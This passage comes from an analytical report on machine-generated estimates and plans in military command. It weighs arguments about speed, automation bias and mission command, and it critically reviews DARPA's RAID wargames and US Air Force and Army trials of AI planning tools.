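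Real systems will usually fall between full independence and simple copying. Suppose the brigade's system confirms 90 per cent of the battalion's true warnings but also repeats half of its false ones. When both systems warn, there is then a 52 per cent chance that the warning is true. Using different drones doesn't guarantee independent warnings if the same model reads both videos. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for forces whose shared AI designs leave too few people thinking differently enough to notice something new, such as a deception. A brigade intelligence officer has to ask which sensor and model produced the second warning before deciding how much weight to give it.

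### The argument from speed

The discussion so far applies to a commander who has time to think. The main military argument for machine estimates is that he won't have that time.

1. The side that decides and acts faster usually wins.
2. Battles will move too fast, and produce too much data, for a staff without AI to keep up.
3. Machine estimates speed up decisions without making them much worse.
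4. So commanders need machine estimates, and an army without them will lose to an army that has them.

The claim that speed wins goes back largely to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who drew on his experience of air combat in the Korean War. Boyd thought the side that moved faster through a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop, would win (Gallitelli, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*). Speed is also part of "decision dominance", which General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, defined as the ability to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary". Breaking Defense reported the phrase as a new Army aim in *Army's New Aim Is 'Decision Dominance'*.

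Murray's "more effectively" is important because a fast decision can be a bad one. The invented battalion commander sent Company C to block what turned out to be supply trucks, which he would have known if he had waited until 7:00. But if the vehicles had been tanks heading for the bridge, waiting would have left him ten minutes to stop them. He had reason to decide quickly because tanks would have reached the bridge soon after the better information arrived. A pilot in a dogfight is always under that kind of time pressure, but a division commander choosing a brigade for the day after tomorrow usually isn't, and his brigades need hours to move however quickly he decides.

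The phrase "speed wins" also appears in the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, a memo from the Pentagon's head to its senior leaders. There it refers to how quickly the department adopts AI. It isn't evidence about tempo in battle, because an army could install new models every month and still take too long to decide.

The claim that staffs can't keep up is a forecast, which Madison and colleagues make in detail and list among the "critical assumptions" behind their work. It's plausible, because every new drone adds video that somebody has to watch. Matei and Reed cite research on information overload which found that more information improves people's decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. If that holds in command posts, a headquarters with more sensors and no better way to filter their data could do worse than it does today.

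The weakest step in the argument is the claim that machine estimates add speed with little loss of quality. Matei and Reed report a simulation by students at West Point in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. That saving is useful, but it doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that short timelines make software errors more dangerous. In the convoy example, this is because a commander in a hurry skips the drone check. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars with AI to bring uncertainty and friction within organisations instead of quick victories, partly because good data may be scarce in war.

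Under Future Combat Systems, an earlier modernisation effort, the Army promised soldiers that they would "see first, understand first", a promise Breaking Defense called hubris. Murray said he didn't think the new technology would "ever be perfect" either. His point is fair, because the alternative to a machine estimate is an estimate by tired officers with late reports, who are also sometimes wrong. The software's mistakes therefore count against using it only if they are more frequent or worse than the staff's.

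The cost-loss model can include time. When a warning means a 37 per cent chance, checking it with the second drone is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 0.63. If waiting costs more, perhaps because enemy artillery has found the convoy, the commander should take the detour at once. The need for speed is then a strong reason to act on an unchecked estimate, but it doesn't justify a habit of skipping checks when there are twenty minutes to spare.

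### The argument from lost practice

Critics of machine estimates in command often start from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with his warning that no model of the art of war can support the commander at all times. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, draws three reasons for doubting such estimates from Clausewitz: counting forces leaves out courage and the will to fight, the enemy's reactions make the effects of any action hard to predict, and much of the information that reaches a commander is wrong.

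Brittain-Hale and Soldaat build on this by arguing that if war can't be reduced to calculation, command depends on what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Talent helps, but officers mostly develop this ability by making their own judgements under uncertainty. An officer who routinely defers to software gets less of that practice. Automation bias then becomes a habit, and his judgement is weaker when he most needs it, such as when the enemy has deceived the software or the network has failed.

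Clausewitz's doubts apply just as much to estimates by human staffs, so they are a weaker argument against machine estimates than they seem. The British underestimated the defenders of Goose Green without using AI. Giving an ambush a 37 per cent chance also acknowledges uncertainty. Gallitelli himself considers force ratios and similar calculations indispensable for planning how many troops a task needs, although he objects to using them to predict who will win. The point about the enemy's reactions is harder to answer, because the enemy chooses how often to set ambushes and can change the 10 per cent rate. If he notices that convoys have begun to ignore warnings, he can set real ambushes where the false warnings used to occur.

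The claim about lost practice is more serious. The best reply is that practice depends on how an army trains, and software could even increase it. An exercise could require commanders to write down their own estimates before they see the machine's, and then score both against what happened. Officers rarely get such clear feedback now. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, who want armies to govern AI actively rather than do without it, recommend similar measures, including records of how commanders reasoned, staff whose job is to challenge conclusions, and a fallback that works without computers.

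That reply holds only if armies set aside the time. A commander gets few large exercises, and the people who run them will be under pressure to show off the new software. Any damage would also appear slowly, in officers who had used machine estimates since they were lieutenants, and nobody has yet had such a career with NGC2. The argument is a reasonable prediction that neither side can test for years, and the precautions are easy enough to take now.

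### Mission command

A related objection is that a general who can watch each company on a screen may be tempted to direct it himself. That would undermine mission command, the US Army's practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how, within the commander's intent. Matei and Reed accept this danger. They also accept a warning by the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that people who trust AI too much could end up taking orders from it in practice.

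They still think AI can help mission command. They propose letting detailed data flow up from the field and having AI send short, selected information back down. In their example, a battalion commander who would have received 40 reports about collapsed bridges instead gets one message that the main supply route is blocked and that the software recommends a named alternative within four hours. He has less to read and more time to decide. They think software should offer him options and leave the decision to him.

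This would help an overloaded battalion, but the commander can't question a report he never receives. Suppose three of the 40 reports said that the alternative route was flooding. The software's ranking would determine whether he hears about them, even though he may know something about that valley that would make him take them seriously. He needs a way to open the full set and a reason to do so occasionally.

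Matei and Reed also suggest tracking how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, as a measure of trust. This rate alone would not show whether commanders were right to adopt them. A convoy commander who obeys every warning has an adoption rate of 100 per cent whether false warnings come on 15 per cent of safe routes, where obeying them all is right, or on 40 per cent, where it is wrong.

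### Who frames the problem

One compromise would limit staffs and their software to support work, such as gathering data, calculating and drafting. The commander alone would frame the problem, set the intent and decide how much risk to accept. Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory gives some basis for leaving prediction to machines and judgement to people. As Georgia Tech summarises it, a decision consists of data, prediction, judgement and action, and judgement means finding the best action in light of one's goals and values.

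Army staffs have never worked within such narrow limits, because a running estimate is supposed to include recommendations. A good logistics officer who says "the afternoon move can't go ahead unless the trucks leave by 9:00" has framed a problem for his commander. The commander can ask him why and overrule him.

Software also frames problems, in places that are harder to see. The ambush warning reflects somebody's decision about risk, which was to catch 80 per cent of ambushes and accept false warnings on 15 per cent of safe routes. A more sensitive setting might catch 95 per cent, with false warnings on 40 per cent. If an ambush counts as a loss of 5, the original setting is better, with an expected loss of 315 per 1,000 routes against 480. If an ambush counts as a loss of 20, the sensitive setting is better, with 555 against 615. The right setting depends on how bad an ambush is, which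 is for the commander to judge. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about airport security, calling the choice between false alarms and misses an inherently subjective value judgement.

Roulston and Smith show that any forecaster who gives a plain yes or no makes assumptions about the user's costs and about how many false alarms the user will tolerate. In one version of their model, allowing for that tolerance raises the best threshold for a cheap precaution to about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. A developer may likewise raise the threshold so that tired soldiers keep listening, but the commander then never sees the 37 per cent warnings he should have acted on.

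Recommending a whole plan involves more such choices. COA-GPT, an experimental program from the Army Research Laboratory, uses a large language model to propose courses of action and then scores them in simulation. According to Gallitelli, it adds 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key ground and subtracts 10 for a friendly unit that is lost or retreats. A plan that trades one friendly unit for one enemy unit therefore scores zero, and a sensible withdrawal lowers the score. Gallitelli compares this with the body counts that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered them an effective measure.

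A commander who picks the highest-ranked of ten plans accepts the scoring that ranked them, even if it doesn't reflect his intent to keep the battalion intact that day. The scores are easy to change, and a research program needs some scoring to start with.

Two changes would give the commander back some control. First, the software could show a probability instead of a bare warning, as Roulston and Smith recommend, because that separates the forecast from the decision. He would still need to know what rate of ambushes the software assumed. Second, he could choose in advance what the software looks for. In a French design described by Matei and Reed, commanders and staff first choose the three to five pieces of information that would most affect their decisions, and the software then monitors those. A commander using this design for convoys would have to say beforehand how many detours he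 would accept to avoid one ambush. Many officers will find it distasteful to weigh soldiers' lives against detours, but if they refuse, the software will use whatever ratio its developers chose.

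## Wargames that set a machine estimate against a human staff

Whether a commander should act on a machine estimate depends partly on how accurate it is and whether his staff could do better. DARPA's RAID programme compared the two in simulated battles against a human enemy. Officers fought some games with a staff of experts and others with software in the staff's place. The researchers then compared the estimates with what the enemy had actually done. RAID is still the closest published test of machine-generated running estimates under controlled conditions, because recent trials, such as an Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense covered in January 2026, have assessed AI-written plans instead.

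### Predicting an enemy who reacts

Planning software before RAID was poor at predicting an enemy. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes a tool called CADET, which could expand an officer's sketch of a brigade attack into as many as 500 detailed tasks in about 20 seconds. For each action, it looked up a likely enemy reaction and a way to counter it. It filled in the details of a strategy that a person had supplied, but it didn't look ahead or account for deception. Yet the officers who reviewed its work thought the plans anticipated the enemy several moves ahead. A plan can impress experienced officers without predicting anything, which is a good reason to score estimates against what the enemy actually does.

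DARPA wanted RAID to make real predictions during a battle. It chose the narrow but difficult problem of an infantry company fighting guerrillas in a city, where the guerrillas know the streets, hide most of their fighters and try to mislead the infantry.

### From enemy positions to predicted moves

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the software's two main parts. The adversarial reasoning module predicted what the enemy would do. The deception reasoning module searched for signs of what the enemy was hiding or faking, and passed the probable positions of hidden fighters to the adversarial module.

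Both modules used a detailed model of the battlefield, including the doors, windows and floors of buildings, the range of each weapon and the speed of each vehicle. They also needed current reports of where both sides were. RAID accepted these reports only as structured data, not as radio calls or written reports, so in the wargames a translation program fed it data directly from the simulator.

Part of the adversarial module estimated the state of mind of each small enemy team. It used a Bayesian belief network, a set of linked probabilities that the software updates as evidence arrives. In an invented example, suppose one enemy team in five is frightened, and when others advance, frightened teams hang back 80 per cent of the time and steady teams 30 per cent. If a team hangs back once, the chance that it is frightened rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If it independently does so again, the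 chance rises to 64 per cent. RAID's network linked many more factors, including goals, emotions and cultural habits.

The software then projected each team's behaviour forward with a method that Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues developed. It simulated many copies of each fighter, known as ghosts, faster than real time. It kept the ghosts whose past moves best matched the real fighter's and continued simulating them into the future, using their paths as the forecast.

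Another part of the adversarial module predicted movement by treating the battle as a game. Trying every combination of moves is impractical, because if each of 20 enemy teams has only five possible moves, there are about 95 trillion combinations for a single step. *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) puts the size of the whole problem at 10 to the power of 10,700, compared with about 10 to the power of 32 for chess.

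RAID used a shortcut called linguistic geometry. The program starts with a goal, such as a platoon reaching a particular building, and builds several sequences of moves that would achieve it. It then adds the enemy's possible counters, such as a machine gun covering the street, and the platoon's replies. After doing this for other goals and units, it groups the sequences and searches among the groups for the best moves. This makes the search far smaller, but it can miss a good move that belongs to none of the groups.

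RAID's search has to assume what the friendly side will do in order to predict the enemy, so RAID also produced recommended moves for the commander. Ownby and Kott call these recommendations a natural and valuable by-product. The prediction assumes that the commander follows them, so if the commander does something else, the enemy may too.

The deception module weighed possible explanations of the evidence by how much the enemy would gain if the commander believed the wrong one. Suppose three fighters appear north of the company. If the commander sends his reserve to meet them, he leaves the south open. A feint would require only a few fighters and gain the enemy a lot, so the module would rate a feint as more likely. It could also give extra weight to a hidden ambush that would be disastrous to miss. This weighting is sensible in a city, but it means the estimate includes a judgement about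 which errors are worst, as the sensitivity setting did for the convoy warnings.

The commander saw the results on a map or as an animation, which showed predicted enemy moves in red, recommended friendly moves in blue, and where firefights were likely.

### The same battle, fought twice

DARPA ran Phase I as two experiments in 2005. In each game, the friendly side had five Stryker armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers, and the enemy had 20 teams of three with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. They fought for about two hours over one square kilometre of a simulated city. In one type of mission, the friendly side had to protect four buildings. The enemy could attack all four or concentrate on one or two, and the friendly commander occasionally gave up one building to protect the others better.

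Five experienced wargamers played the enemy. They could move their teams anywhere and use any tactics. The organisers didn't say whether the opposing commander had human or software help, and interviews afterwards confirmed that the wargamers couldn't tell.

The commander had a staff of four, two operations experts and two intelligence experts, in half of the games and RAID in the other half. The same commander fought each battle both ways, several days apart and in varying order, to limit the effect of having seen the scenario before. The organisers discarded a few pairs of games because the comparison was contaminated.

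This is a strong design. A talented commander or an easy mission affects both halves of a pair, so neither gives the software an unfair advantage. The enemy players did not know whether they were facing RAID, which kept them from fighting differently against it, deliberately or not. But this also kept them from learning how to fool the software, as the enemy did with the wrecked cars in the convoy example.

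It would have helped to include a condition in which the commander fought with neither staff nor software. Ownby and Kott point out that a commander below battalion level doesn't usually have a dedicated staff during a battle, so he would normally fight without either. Software that matches four experts could therefore help him considerably. It is also possible that neither the staff nor the software made much difference to the result.

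### Battle scores

The researchers scored each game by combining mission progress, enemy and friendly casualties, and harm to civilians. They weighted these factors differently for each type of mission, and operational experts reviewed the weights. DARPA's funding criteria, reprinted with a magazine article by Kott in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind* (2008), required one or two people with RAID to score at least as well as a full staff without it.

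Kott and Ownby give the scores of all nine valid pairs from the experiment of April 2005.

| Pair | With RAID | With staff | RAID's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.91 | 69.76 | +2.15 |
| 2 | 78.34 | 75.07 | +3.27 |
| 3 | 84.66 | 86.81 | −2.15 |
| 4 | 74.22 | 78.11 | −3.89 |
| 5 | 83.04 | 73.35 | +9.69 |
| 6 | 80.25 | 81.41 | −1.16 |
| 7 | 94.83 | 82.93 | +11.90 |
| 8 | 89.31 | 85.92 | +3.39 |
| 9 | 81.09 | 79.30 | +1.79 |

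RAID led in six of the nine pairs, and its average lead across all nine was 2.8 points. Without pairs 5 and 7, the average lead was about half a point.

In the second experiment, the average score over nine pairs was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Over both experiments, RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would still score higher in 11 or more pairs 24 per cent of the time by chance.

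Counting wins ignores the size of each lead, so for the second experiment Ownby and Kott also report a standard deviation of 10 points and a statistical significance of 81 per cent. The significance figure matches a standard t-test on the nine differences. With nine pairs, the uncertainty in the average lead is 10 divided by the square root of 9, or 3.3 points, slightly more than the lead of 3.2. If RAID and the staff were equal, chance would produce a lead that large about 19 per cent of the time. Subtracting this from 100 gives the 81 per cent, which is therefore not the probability that RAID was better.

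The same calculation reproduces Kott and Ownby's figure of 92.6 per cent for April, which means that chance alone would have produced such a lead about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability is 5 per cent or less, so neither experiment's result is significant. Pooling all 18 pairs gives about 6 per cent, still slightly above that limit.

Ownby and Kott nevertheless claim "statistically significant evidence" that RAID's predictions were as accurate and effective as the staff's, and on average more effective. The scores don't show that RAID was more effective at the usual level of statistical significance, but they give better support to the claim that it was about as effective. By the same test, the second experiment makes it unlikely that RAID was more than about three points worse than the staff, a small margin when the April scores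 ranged from 70 to 95. This is a respectable result, since RAID only had to match four experts.

### Positions, frightened teams and feints

RAID had a clearer lead in predicting where enemy teams would go. The staff's errors were on average twice as large as RAID's. In some games RAID predicted the movements of 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. Both RAID and the staff predicted more accurately as a battle went on and the enemy's destinations became clearer.

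The wargamers had instructions to act out emotions with certain enemy teams and log what they did. In the second experiment, RAID and the staff found largely the same demoralised teams, but RAID found them 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game, RAID identified a "cowardly" team on the company's flank. The commander kept moving instead of reinforcing the flank, which saved him time because the estimate was right and the team never attacked. But a player acting frightened on instruction may be easier to recognise than a frightened guerrilla, and a real team that hangs back may be preparing an ambush.

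The enemy attempted nine feints, of which RAID detected four and the staff three. Ownby and Kott accept that this difference isn't statistically significant. More strikingly, both missed most of the feints even though they could see every enemy team. These counts also mean little without the number of false alarms, because a system that called every movement a feint would have detected all nine.

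All these results come from games with complete information, in which both sides always knew the position, strength and movement of every team. The organisers also paused the battle every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions. These conditions kept the problem manageable for immature software, but they removed much of the work of a running estimate. In Phase I, the invented battalion's intelligence officer would have seen the missing vehicles instead of having to judge whether they were in the wood.

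### A mostly hidden enemy

In later games, the friendly side began knowing the positions of only 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy. The commander then received only what his soldiers and sensors could realistically observe, such as several fighters on a roof or machine-gun fire from a window (Kott and Milks, 2016, *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*). The enemy used ambushes, remotely controlled bombs and civilian spies.

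Each experiment had 20 to 30 games, all with different starting situations and missions. The organisers randomly split the games into two groups, one with a human staff and one with RAID, and experts considered the groups roughly comparable. This design replaced the matched pairs of Phase I and was a weaker safeguard, because one group could still have received harder battles.

To compare the estimates, Kott and Milks adapted a measure from weapons testing called circular error probable, the radius within which half of a weapon's shots land. They drew a circle around each estimated enemy position and enlarged all the circles together until they contained half of the enemy's real positions. That radius, in metres, was the error of the whole estimate. They had also considered standard mathematical measures of distance, but one needed too much computing and others meant little to military experts.

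By this measure, 60 per cent of RAID's estimates had an error of 76 metres or less, and 60 per cent of the staff's had an error of 115 metres or less. The error was 50 metres or less in 33.9 per cent of RAID's estimates and 9.6 per cent of the staff's. These were estimates of where the enemy was at that moment, not predictions of where he would go next.

A small radius can hide a large mistake, because half of the enemy may be outside the circles. Suppose there are four enemy teams. The nearest symbols on the software's map are 20, 40, 300 and 900 metres from them, and the nearest on the staff's map are 60, 70, 80 and 90 metres away. The software wins, with an error of 40 metres against 70, because only the two closest teams count. But the staff placed every team within 90 metres, while the software missed one by 900, and that team could ambush the company. If three of the four teams had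 to be inside the circles, the staff would win, with an error of 80 metres against 300. Kott and Milks acknowledge this flaw and say that a cut-off of 60 per cent instead of 50 could have led to significantly different conclusions.

Unless both sides have to plot the same number of enemy teams, the measure also doesn't penalize false symbols, because extra symbols can only reduce the radius. A map with an enemy on every street corner would score well, but a commander couldn't use it to choose a route.

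Timing may also have contributed to RAID's lead. The computer logged RAID's estimate every minute, whereas the staff had to enter theirs in a data-collection tool and produced a new one about every 15 minutes. A team walking at four kilometres an hour covers 39 metres, the gap between 76 and 115 metres, in about 35 seconds. If the staff's map was even a minute old when the researchers compared it with the real positions, its age could explain much of the gap for moving teams. Faster updates are an advantage of software, but some of the staff's delay came from recording their estimates for the experiment.

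More frequent logging also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Twelve two-hour games would give 1,440 estimates from RAID and 96 from the staff. But RAID's estimates at 10:01 and 10:02 would be almost identical, so the number of independent tests is closer to the number of games.

Kott's magazine article gives a more cautious assessment than these percentages, describing RAID's predictions as comparable to those of a competent staff and only occasionally significantly more accurate. That is probably the safer conclusion from the programme as a whole, especially since Kott managed it for DARPA and had good reason to present it well.

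### Human experts as the yardstick

Kott and Milks tested RAID against people instead of setting a maximum error because differences in error can reflect the enemy more than the system. For example, a system's error might be 60 metres against a careless enemy and 200 metres against a clever one. They propose judging software against experts who receive the same reports. If S is the real situation, S′ the software's estimate and S″ the experts' estimate, the software's error |S − S′| has to be smaller than the experts' error |S − S″| with at least some agreed probability.

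They argue that the difference between the software's error and the experts' error will stay roughly constant however good the enemy is at deception. Their proof assumes that the two estimates are always within a certain distance of each other, which limits how much their errors can differ. But if that distance is small, the proof already assumes that the software is about as accurate as the experts, and if it is large, the conclusion allows almost any difference between their errors.

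An enemy may also fool the software but not the experts, or the reverse. A wrecked car might deceive a model that analyses video but not a sergeant, and the sergeant might fall for a trick that matches what he learnt in training. Software that outperforms the staff against one group of wargamers may therefore not do so against a different enemy.

Beating a human staff may also be a low standard. Joe Moore, a retired colonel, commanded the opposing force at the National Training Center from 2001 to 2005 and later advised RAID. He said in Kott's article that visiting units could rarely predict his force's positions or intentions. Software could predict better than those units and still be too inaccurate to guide a platoon down a street.

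*Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) gives one explanation for the staff's errors. Staff members often applied a pattern or doctrine they had learnt earlier and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when the enemy tried something new. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff deferred to their own training rather than to a machine. The software did not favour familiar patterns in this way. In Phase I interviews, staff and players also said that RAID kept track of every enemy team and wasn't distracted by single events.

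The staff's estimates were also less accurate in games where its members consulted each other more often. Kott and colleagues suggest that the discussions used up attention. But confusing battles could have caused both the extra discussion and the worse estimates. They also found that commanders with more accurate estimates achieved better battle scores, but an easy battle could improve both.

### Commanders who had to follow the software

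The later games usually took place in comfortable conference rooms, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the physical and psychological stress of battle. Kott and Milks preferred simulation because real operations rarely leave an accurate record of enemy positions, and live exercises are expensive and hard to control. DARPA put RAID in a vehicle with soldiers in 2007, but the controlled comparison with a staff comes from the wargames. The comfortable conditions could have favoured either the staff or the software. Exhaustion would make a staff less accurate and leave the software unaffected, but a tired commander might also misread the software's map.

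A rule in Phase I matters more for questions of trust. Commanders who had RAID had to follow its general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. Ownby and Kott wanted the scores to reflect the software's advice, which is reasonable in a test of software. But because commanders had to rely on RAID, the games couldn't measure how much they would have done so by choice. The games also couldn't show whether a commander who thought RAID had misjudged the enemy would have been right to reject its advice.

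The rule also makes it harder to separate the effect of RAID's estimates from that of its recommendations. RAID's predictions of enemy moves depended on the friendly moves it assumed. When the commander made those moves, the predictions may have been more accurate than they would be for an officer who made his own plan. Commanders said in interviews that they did better partly because RAID's detailed plan showed them the importance of timing. Some of the lead in the battle scores may therefore come from the plan rather than from a better picture of the enemy.

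In the later games, a commander could call up RAID's estimate with one click and typically did so every 5 to 15 minutes. This frequency doesn't show whether he believed the estimate or changed his orders because of it. Waldo Freeman, a retired major general who advised the programme and was sceptical of it at first, thought RAID was most valuable for helping commanders under pressure to think about the tactical problem. A commander could get that benefit even from an estimate he rejected.

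Another DARPA programme of the same period, Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control, gives some idea of how commanders use good information when they are free to interpret it. Soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought simulated battles with software that combined sensor data into one shared picture. According to Kott and colleagues, commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. They and their staffs often dismissed or misread correct reports, and they overestimated how complete their picture was, perhaps because the displays made them feel they could see everything. If commanders treated RAID's estimates in the same way, their orders would often not benefit from its greater accuracy.

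## Trials of AI plans against plans made by staffs

RAID estimated what the enemy was doing, while most recent trials test software that writes plans for one's own side. Organisers can time how long the software takes to produce a course of action (a candidate plan), ask experts whether the plan would work, have an opponent fight against it, or check whether the commander makes a better decision with the software than without it. Nearly all the published results come from timing and expert ratings, which are the easiest to arrange.

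### The Air Force sprint of September 2025

The best-known result comes from DASH 3, the US Air Force's third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that software produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

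Six companies and a team from the battle laboratory built the tools in two weeks. Planners from the American, Canadian and British forces had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The planners and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance.

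Several conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but not other kinds of operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, which Ohlund said was not a problem for the software.

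A good memory for an unfamiliar briefing is an advantage, because wars produce unfamiliar problems. But the 48 per cent came from overloaded people doing unfamiliar work, and a staff planning a routine airstrike might do much better. Familiar material can change the comparison. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a small Brazilian test of knowledge and speed, not planning, in which four air force analysts and an AI system answered ten questions on doctrine. Three analysts got all ten right, while the fourth and the AI system each got eight. The AI system finished in 7 minutes, and the analysts took between 15 and 42.

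The company behind the 97 per cent had also prepared the data by putting all the figures into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written parts of the briefing for its software. The published time of under a minute doesn't include this work. If the preparation took two hours, and each plan then took the software one minute, compared with 19 minutes for a staff, the software would be slower overall for the first six plans and faster from the seventh. It would suit a headquarters that plans repeatedly from the same data better than one that faces a new problem once.

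The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for the human planners in general. The best of several scores is partly luck. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges rated 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 95 per cent. Luck of that size can't explain the 49-point gap, but the typical tool may have scored much closer to the humans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives scores for the other tools.

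The share of viable options may also understate what a staff can deliver, because a staff doesn't carry out every option it writes. If it writes three, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is. This figure assumes that the mistakes are independent, but one misunderstanding can spoil all three options. The staff also has to recognise which option is viable.

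### Who decided what was viable

Henley's article doesn't name the judges or state how many there were, how they scored the plans, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation to the Air Force without further detail. According to War on the Rocks, the standard was essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces.

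The rules matter because judges could have checked the plans against the spreadsheets in the briefing. Software that copied the figures accurately would do well on such a check, even if the figures were wrong for real missiles. What the judges knew about who wrote each plan also matters, since an officer who admires or resents the new tools may mark their plans differently.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the planners, told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. That is compatible with the 97 per cent, because a workable plan can still need improvement. Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

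Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in his team's method for developing a plan that a force can carry out. If software handled all 13, got each one right 97 per cent of the time and made independent errors that nobody caught, 67 per cent of the plans would be free of error. A staff that checks the work between steps could do much better.

In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), Brazilian fighter pilots rated the answers three AI models each gave to five questions about two aircraft fighting one. The models' average ratings were between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5. The pilots rated the relevance of the retrieved passages only 3.67, which shows the developers what to fix. These ratings measure whether pilots find the answers acceptable, and nobody flew the tactics against an opponent.

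### The rest of the series

The three sprints of 2025 gave the software different tasks, so their results don't form a trend.

| Sprint | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, June | Determine which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Decisions seven times faster | No more mistakes than humans |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | Ten options in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | About as accurate as humans |
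| DASH 3, September | Generate courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, against 48% |

The quality result for DASH 2 comes from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude warned that not all the plans were completely viable. The errors were subtle, like overlooking which sensor would work in the weather. Both descriptions can be true if the human planners made about as many mistakes. The Department of War also projects that, in one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent.

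Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem, so he will look only at the few that the software ranks highest. But the ranking can put faulty plans at the top. Suppose 97 of 100 plans correctly include a refuelling stop and take between 60 and 90 minutes, while the other three leave it out and so appear to take 45 minutes. If the software ranks the plans by time, the officer sees the three faulty ones first.

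In the final demonstrations of DASH 2, the organisers compared people working alone with people using the tools. This is the right comparison for a headquarters, because staff would read the software's plans before sending them out. But the published figures cover only the number of options and the software's accuracy, not the quality of the options the crews finally chose. *Air Force advances AI tools*, in the Dayton Daily News, reports that Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, expects people and machines together to outperform either alone, but the published results don't test that prediction.

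In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool from different developers. One identified objects of interest, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. One participant, air battle manager Captain Adam Sochia, estimated that his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Ohlund described similar early trends but said the analysis was still under way.

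A later sprint compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and showed developers and operators measurements of each run as it happened. It focused on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports the participants' favourable conclusions but gives no figures for speed, quality or success against an opponent.

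### COA-GPT

The Army has taken a different approach with COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's experimental planner. A user first has to tell it what the plan should achieve. Amar Marathe, who manages the project, considers communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle when the soldiers and systems are spread out. In the current version, leaders at several echelons can draw on a shared map.

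The commander of the invented battalion could draw an arrow to the bridge and a line across the northern road that he wants Company C to hold. The drawing shows clearly which road he means. It is less suited to showing that he would rather arrive late than lose a company, so he would still have to put that into words or numbers.

Planners then compare the proposed courses of action by their results in simulation. The points system that Gallitelli describes therefore measures success against a simulated enemy. This is a harder test than asking judges whether a plan is feasible, because a force can still lose units when it follows a feasible plan. But a plan may score well because the simulated enemy behaves foolishly. The score also doesn't show whether seeing the options would help a commander choose better.

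In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, as part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment. The stated aim was to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. The U.S. Army account describes the map interface and the role of soldiers' feedback, but gives no planning times, ratings, battle results or comparison with a staff. The trial was a demonstration and does not yet show whether the plans are good.

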